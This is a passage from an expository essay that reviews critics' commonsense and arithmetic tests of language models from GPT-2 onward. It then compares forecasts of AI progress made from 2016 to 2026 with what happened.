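In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. When a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been a fair test of whether a machine could learn such things from data alone, that it had failed, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

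When GPT-3 appeared, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried again. OpenAI had not given them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran 157 tests for them in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists them all. In one, you accidentally add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than a doorway, and GPT-3 has you cut the door in half with a saw. In MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and said it was not a reliable interpreter of the world.

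They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard, and had already discarded any that a game powered by GPT-3 answered reasonably. Their list is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 had these weaknesses, but it doesn't show how common they were.

The full list also shows that the failures could change with the sampling setting. Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings, one that always picks the most probable next token and one that allows some randomness. GPT-3's answer at the first setting was to saw the door in half, but at the second it was to take the table apart. In another prompt, someone at a party stirs lemonade with a cigarette. When randomness was allowed, GPT-3 went on to describe the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting,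 it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), he reports that it got five to seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly the answers are graded, and he gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts the earlier GPT-3 had failed. It now said to remove the legs of the table. Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the prompts. "I left my keys at a booth in the back of the pub", followed by "My keys are now", suggests that the keys have moved, and GPT-3 completed the sentence by saying they were in a purse. When he asked directly where someone's keys would be, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

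Alexander expected bigger models to fix most such mistakes within a year or two, but he did not claim to have refuted Marcus. He wrote that a programmer could stop ELIZA from saying hello again in the middle of a conversation, and it would still have nothing like real intelligence. He argued that none of Marcus's examples showed what the models lacked.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that the models were improving but saw "zero qualitative change". Davis had rerun the full set of questions from 2020 and found a much smaller gain, with fewer wild answers but also some "backsliding", where the newer model failed a question that the old one had passed. Alexander couldn't have seen any backsliding because he tested only questions that the old models had got wrong.

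The rerun has a serious flaw, because an unchanged model could have produced a similar result by chance. Suppose a model answers each of these prompts sensibly half the time, at random. Anyone who collects six of its failures and runs the same model again should expect three good answers, and has a 34% chance of at least four. Alexander found four clear successes among the six GPT-3 prompts. Marcus and Davis's selection had the opposite bias, making the model look worse, because they threw out questions it could answer.

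In his title, Alexander also credits size, though his test could not isolate its effect. He called the newer GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus identifies it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on instructions and people's ratings. That training may account for much of the improvement.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of bad physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting GPT-4. Such a bet is almost impossible to lose, because someone who tries 1,000 questions on a model that is right 99% of the time will find about ten failures. Marcus conceded that GPT-4 might make fewer absurd mistakes per attempt, and that it might take three paragraphs rather than one to make it fail. Those would be large improvements, but he wouldn't have counted them as evidence that the model had a better grasp of the world.

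### A pushed table and a transported bridge

In early 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more exact prediction in a podcast interview. If you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and people who tried the example on it and its successors reported correct answers.

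By then LeCun had stated the answer himself in an interview with a published transcript, so a later model could have been trained on it. But the models could probably have learned the answer without the transcript. People seldom write that objects move with the table they are on, but they often write about drinks that spilled when somebody bumped into a table. LeCun seems to have assumed that a model can learn a fact only if text states it, but descriptions of the fact's consequences may be enough.

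A 2024 Freethink article tests similar knowledge with a less familiar question. You put a tomato and a carrot on a plate, turn the plate upside down to look for marks, and slowly turn it back. How many vegetables are on top? Models of the time often got questions like this wrong, even though understanding why objects move with a table should be enough to work out that they fall off a plate turned upside down. The article dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is not evidence about the models of late 2026.

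LeCun has not given up the general claim. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as accepting that language models work well in two domains where reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. For everyday matters that need some common sense, he says, "they're just never going to get there". A single correct answer would not refute this, because the claim doesn't specify a question that the models will always fail.

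In 2022, Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 deliberately nonsensical questions. According to its answers, the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, it didn't know that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought people had been fooled because they asked it easy questions whose answers were already in published text.

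The following year, at about the time Hofstadter described his own change of view, GPT-4 got some of these questions right in an informal trial. But the original failure was never strong evidence that GPT-3 had "no concepts". A question that begins "When was" implies that the event happened, and in most text a date follows such a question. GPT-3 might have answered differently if asked whether anyone can walk across the Channel, or if told that some of the questions were nonsense. Hofstadter and Bender showed that it didn't object to absurd questions on its own. That is a real fault in a program people use to look up facts, but a program with this fault could still represent the Channel as water.

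### What a fresh variant adds

Critics usually explain what the right answer would have been, so once an example is famous, its answer may enter the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. Marcus and Davis wrote that the natural way to get the table through the doorway was to tip it on its side or take off its legs, and the 2022 version of GPT-3 suggested removing the legs. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Marcus could not rule out that someone had added the examples.

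Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that a model will pass it, however. One of the GPT-3 prompts, in which Janet and Penny discuss buying Jack a toy top, goes back to Eugene Charniak in 1972. Half a century later, the newer GPT-3 still got it wrong, writing that Jack "will like a bottom".

A fresh variant keeps the kind of problem but changes the details, so that a model can't repeat a published answer. The best variants also change the right answer. For instance, if the doorway is wider than the table, nobody has to remove any legs. Nonsense questions need variants that sound absurd but describe something real. An American businessman bought London Bridge and had it rebuilt in Arizona, so a model that has learned to reject all questions about moving bridges will wrongly reject a question about it.

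Alexander tried a similar example of his own for each prompt. He reports that the results ruled out OpenAI having added Marcus's examples by hand, but he doesn't print his own examples. One new example per prompt can't show how reliable a model is. Testing reliability requires many variants, several runs of each, and questions that the old model passed as well as ones it failed.

### Multiplication

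Arithmetic makes it easy to test models without reusing published problems, because there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that cast Yejin Choi as a skeptic, tested models on multiplying such pairs. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Both were nearly perfect on the smallest problems and got almost none right on the largest, which had up to five digits in each number.

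To test whether more training would help, the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step. Finally, in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000, they kept training it long after it had mastered the training problems. They hoped for a sudden improvement like the one Nanda's small network had shown with modular addition, but neither run produced one.

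The wrong answers often had some correct digits. In 347 × 682 = 236,654, the last digit depends only on 7 × 2 = 14, and the first digits of the two numbers roughly determine the size of the answer. Dziri and colleagues calculated in advance which digits a model could get from such shortcuts, and found that the models had learned these shortcuts. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and had not learned a general method.

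They also argued that errors would accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance of getting *n* steps right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step calculation comes out right only about 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues inferred that models of this kind might be inherently limited on complex problems, and that telling them to work step by step could not solve this.

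The formula assumes that nobody catches a mistake. A person doing long multiplication can look back and correct a digit, and developers have since trained reasoning models with rewards for right answers, which encourages the models to check their work. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would also raise the 37% to about 90%. Language models have since reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both take far more reasoning than multiplying two three-digit numbers. Lean checked each step of the proof, so errors could not build up unnoticed.

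The broad conclusion that such models would break down on long chains of reasoning has therefore not held up, though the finding about the GPT models of 2023 still stands. A model that can run a short program now gets these multiplications right every time, but this doesn't contradict *Faith and Fate*, which was about models working without tools. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on the newest models without tools.

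### Potemkin understanding

A more recent criticism concerns the tests themselves. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam is accepted as proof that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions can expose the mistake.

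In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A set of questions is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

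Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then answered correctly that its words didn't rhyme. To reduce the chance that the models had seen the examples in training, the researchers took some of the literary ones from poetry competitions held after training ended and had doctoral students in economics write examples for game theory.

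Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The last two figures are ordinary error rates. For classifying, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would equal chance, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

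These are high error rates for concepts that the models could define. But the argument only works if people who can define a concept can also use it, and the researchers didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. Teachers meet plenty of students who can recite a definition but not apply it. When the researchers made the keystone stricter by requiring the models to classify several examples correctly as well, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This answers part of the objection but doesn't replace a comparison with people.

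It is also unclear whether newer training methods reduce the problem. In one test, models produced an example or non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered those, and graded the answers. o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, was somewhat better than V3 at classifying examples but worse at editing them.

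The study's models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have rerun the study on models from late 2026. Melanie Mitchell gave a similar example in 2026 of a model failing at questions about its own story, but she gave no failure rate, so we can't tell whether the problem has shrunk.

### Which examples have fallen

The first group below includes only examples that a larger model passed without any new kind of training, which rules out nearly everything that people have retested on chatbots. The last group contains examples that no later model is known to have passed, which does not show that the newest models still fail them.

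| Outcome | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fell to scaling alone | "Three plus five equals" (GPT-2, 2019) | GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers |
| Fell after new training or tools | Advice about the bear (GPT-2, 2019) | Ordinary use of chatbots |
| | Most of the 15 prompts that Alexander reran (GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2020) | A small rerun in 2022, using only past failures |
| | Object on a pushed table (LeCun, 2022) | Informal trials |
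| | At least some of Hofstadter's nonsense questions (GPT-3, 2022) | An informal trial of GPT-4 |
| | Three-digit multiplication (GPT-4, 2023) | Exact when the model can run a program |
| Not known to have fallen | Defining a concept but misusing it (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) | No rerun on newer models |
| | Writing a story but failing questions about it (Mitchell, 2026) | A description without a failure rate |

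## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

Forecasters name an event, a date and a probability, so anyone can check their predictions afterwards. People who publish a language model's foolish answer seldom say when they expect a later model to get it right. The forecasts don't address whether AI understands, only what it will do, but they show how well people who thought carefully about these systems anticipated their progress.

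### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website where forecasters win money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have achieved on four standard tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two involved recognizing actions in videos and classifying small pictures that had been altered to fool the system.

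*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, they expected a best score of 57.1%, and the actual best was 68%. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognition of altered pictures improved somewhat more slowly.

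The forecasters also gave a range for each score, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. If forecasters are well calibrated, such ranges miss one time in ten. If the four results were independent, the chance of two or more misses would be

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05.

The same improvements in language models raised scores on both MMLU and MATH, so the forecasters' two misses are closer to one mistake than two. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but would very likely still have missed the MATH one. Most contestants seem to have made the same mistake, since one who missed two of the questions badly reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he or she still finished 70th out of 146.

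The size of the forecasting error on MATH also depended on timing. Google's model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If they had come out a day later, Steinhardt would have had to report that the forecasters overestimated progress on MATH.

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the contestants. Nobody had recorded such researchers' forecasts in advance, so he relied on indirect evidence. He had thought the contestants' forecasts for MATH were too high, and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. At least one person had also told his group that the test was pointless because the problems were far beyond what any model could do.

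A year later Steinhardt partly changed his mind. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU record was somewhat above the middle. Forecasters on another website, Metaculus, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, although Steinhardt had warned them. Their middle estimate was 72.5%, but he had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%.

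AI experts who recorded numerical forecasts that year also did fairly well. Steinhardt's low opinion of experts had come from hallway conversations, and he concluded that people should trust experts' formal forecasts more than their casual remarks. Experts who choose to register a forecast may also be better at forecasting than those who don't. Steinhardt's conclusion rests on very few questions, but it is a reason to be cautious about what researchers say in interviews, where they aren't paid for accuracy.

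### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and biology with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events. The 169 participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The four main results on AI surprised both groups.

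| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One way to score a forecast is with −ln p, the penalty developers use to train language models, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. For the Olympiad, the experts' penalty is about 2.5 and the superforecasters' about 3.8. A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.7.

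In the first stage of the tournament, in about July, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH record would still be below 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, and Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better partly because they knew about this result in time. The superforecasters raised their estimates in the later stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest and took its first results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

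Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI may also have come less from knowledge of AI than from optimism about technology. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, which moved slowly. Different experts answered the different questions, so this evidence for optimism as the explanation is only suggestive.

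Individual participants also failed to beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who expect little change will do well on such questions but badly on questions about AI progress.

### How the forecasts of AI researchers moved after ChatGPT

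Katja Grace and her co-authors have repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do various things. They surveyed 738 people in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2,778 in October 2023, after GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the results. In 2022 respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023 that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved only one year earlier.

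To get these dates, Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve, Fᵢ(t), which gives the probability that respondent i assigned to the event happening by year t. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, and it may not match anyone's own forecast. If five of ten people were certain that something would happen by 2035 and the other five were certain that it wouldn't happen this century, the headline date would be 2035. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment.

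The wording of the question matters even more. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability that the event would happen within a given number of years, and asked the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability. The first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. When the question was about automating all occupations, the combined date was 2116, about 70 years later than the 2047 date for automating all tasks, although the two events seem nearly the same. The 2047 date itself therefore deserves little weight. The shift since 2022 is firmer evidence, because both surveys used the same mixture of questions. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents gave an earlier date than the combined figure for 2022.

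The respondents weren't the same people, so the surveys don't show that any individual changed their mind. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the answers. Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than the headline date. The 50% dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, ChatGPT seems to have changed people's general sense of where AI was heading more than their expectations about particular tasks such as folding laundry.

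Over a longer period, many forecasts moved later. The 2025 version of Grace and colleagues' paper compares forecasts for the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey. Researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of these tasks, so expert opinion had not been moving steadily towards expecting faster progress before ChatGPT arrived.

### The Metasurvey's predictions about linguistics

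The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey included three statements about the future of the field. Half of the respondents who took a side agreed that explicit linguistic structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for solving some important practical problems. Fifty-one percent said the same of expert-designed inductive biases (assumptions built into a system to steer what it learns). Sixty-one percent thought it likely that findings from linguistics or cognitive science would clearly inspire one of the most-cited systems in 2030.

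None of these can be scored yet, and the first two may never be. They have no deadline and name no problem, so however many successes models have without built-in grammar, someone could still point to an important unsolved problem. The evidence since 2022 counts against them, because the leading language models got much better at translating, summarizing and answering questions without anyone giving them an explicit grammar. But a defender of expert-designed structure could point to Lean, the language in which mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People designed its rules, and the model's success depended on them. This example counts only if the structure can be outside the network and a proof is a problem in natural language processing.

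Anyone can check the third prediction against citation counts after 2030, but they will still have to decide what counts as clear inspiration. Neural networks took their name from the brain, and a generous judge could trace almost any system back to cognitive science. Agreeing with these statements therefore doesn't show that a respondent underestimated language models, though some who agreed probably did.

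### Radiologists and other forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had believed for decades that neural networks could understand, made one of the best-known failed forecasts about AI. He said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks well-known predictions, counts this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has a shortage of them.

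Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, but the ledger records whether AI had displaced them by about 2021. A program could be better at finding tumours in scans without reducing the demand for radiologists, because they also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. The workforce figures therefore count more directly against his advice to stop training radiologists than against his technical forecast. Following that advice could have done harm, since hospitals that had done so would now be even shorter of staff.

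The ledger's other misses are all forecasts for 2025 by people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. Of the five forecasts settled in the ledger by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had made a bet about it with the researcher Paul Christiano. The ledger covers the most publicized predictions, and cautious forecasts rarely get publicity, so its success rate of one in five is not typical.

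Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organization, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, where large groups of people make forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. It gave readers that summer little reason to think that Steinhardt's contestants were about to make the opposite mistake and underestimate progress.

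### Forecasts made since the end of 2024

Forecasters had more experience with language models by the end of 2024, and some of them did well. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results. The predictions were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with known answers, and for RE-Bench, another test. They were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of computer security. The respondents had some help because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%.

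Other, later forecasts were much worse. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about how soon AI might match people, scored his own and other people's predictions over the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but had still underestimated it. The table gives some forecasts that can now be compared with results. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

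| Made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | Survey respondents | FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Survey respondents | OSWorld score, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| From August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| From August 2025 | Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
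| Spring 2026 | Panel of experts | Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the people answering the same questions, but he expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than earlier respondents had correctly expected for the end of 2025. He says one of his mistakes was to think in percentage points. If scores grow by a constant ratio, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but people who see the first rise as only two points of progress will expect just two more.

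Todd also found that some forecasts held up. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by 2026, and there wasn't one. The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though in his view only a little. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to favor the conclusion that nearly everyone was too cautious. But he gives the numbers, including those for two of his own forecasts that were badly wrong.

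The experts in the last row belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month, the institute asks AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for new predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. When that survey opened, the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The experts expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a new measurement put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

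The panel also recorded the same people's answers at two different times, which the Grace surveys did not. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity, a "technology of the century", is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Despite nine months of rapid progress, about three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

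The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The typical expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Nobody will be able to check these forecasts for a long time unless the event comes much sooner than predicted.

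Even forecasts of nearer events can be hard to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

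### The mathematical results of 2026

Forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems fit for a top journal by about 2045. They gave the same chance that it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by about 2050. Todd reports that the estimate was about 2054 in a similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

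The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came somewhat closer. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gives a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Riemann proof counts even for someone who gives Alpöge most of the credit, because substantial help is enough. The proof doesn't refute a 20% forecast, since one in five such events should happen, but it took only about one year of the more than four that the panel had allowed.

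Todd had given the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Close observers of AI, including Gowers, were also surprised in 2026. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI progress, predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls deciding, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, that this forecast was clearly wrong. When she scored it, she found the outcome more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her forecast for software tasks was easier to score, as it had seemed clearly too low by early March.

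The results in mathematics also changed forecasts about AI in other fields. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

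Three days earlier, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had also moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Lifland is the forecaster whose 2021 prediction for MATH was far too low. The group now expects that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most optimistic member, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group's main reason for the change was an estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so no one will be able to score it if governments do.

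Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower change, was less impressed. In a debate hosted by Patel on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI research done by AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His middle estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. He and Patel disagree less than it seems, because full automation includes physical work and Patel's forecast is about expertise. Patel's dates are also harder to score because he has attached no probability to them.

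### Forecasts about AI as a forecaster

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In Metaculus contests in the spring of 2025, a team of the best AI forecasters had scored about 20 points per question below a team of professionals. By the summer of 2026 the difference was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

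Cowen's estimate looks much better than Silver's, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. AI systems hadn't quite matched the top forecasters, if that means matching each of the best people.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, reversed his view on the same question. In 2025 he wrote that even the strongest language models were no match for top human forecasters on questions about politics or society. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) that they were now close. He had doubted that such models were the right tool because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge, but the solutions to open mathematical problems persuaded him otherwise. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, which gives him an interest in the new conclusion, but the contest results support it.

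### No record of who was right and what they believed about understanding

De Neufville and Todd both say their forecasts were too low because they thought the models lacked new insight. If people who thought language models understood nothing had consistently made worse forecasts than those who disagreed, that would be a practical reason to prefer the second group's judgment, whatever understanding turns out to be. But no published dataset appears to record both people's views on understanding and the accuracy of their forecasts.

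The Metasurvey asked people about understanding, but it didn't ask them for dates or probabilities that anyone could score.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurately participants in the 2022 tournament predicted the near future with how much risk they thought various threats, including AI, pose to humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a general outlook on AI goes with good forecasting. It doesn't show whether beliefs about AI understanding do, because many people fear AI without thinking it understands anything, and many others think it understands but don't fear it. Most of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy also weren't about AI.

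The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could supply the missing data by adding two questions, one on whether current models understand language and one on whether a model trained on text ever could. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked the panel's members which cognitive limitations experts will still see in AI in 2030. It plans to continue the panel until 2028 and compare "schools of thought" among the members. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may show which experts adjust best to new evidence.

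Until someone does this, the individual cases prove very little. Marcus, who doubts that the models grasp anything about the world, dismissed a forecast about mathematics that came true. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was too early, and he thinks the models do understand. Anyone could add examples on either side, and would probably choose those that supported their own view. Forecasters generally underestimated AI, but that doesn't show that doubts about understanding were the cause. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most, and they may have just relied on the rule that most things change slowly.

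Even with the right data, a comparison covering 2021 to 2026 would tend to make anyone who was optimistic look accurate, whatever their reasons, because AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. A fair test would also need questions that optimists could get wrong, such as how soon robots will fold laundry or how many radiologists will have jobs. A sceptic about language model understanding who got those questions right and the mathematics questions wrong might have the same overall score as a believer who did the opposite.

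## When expert intuition is a reliable guide

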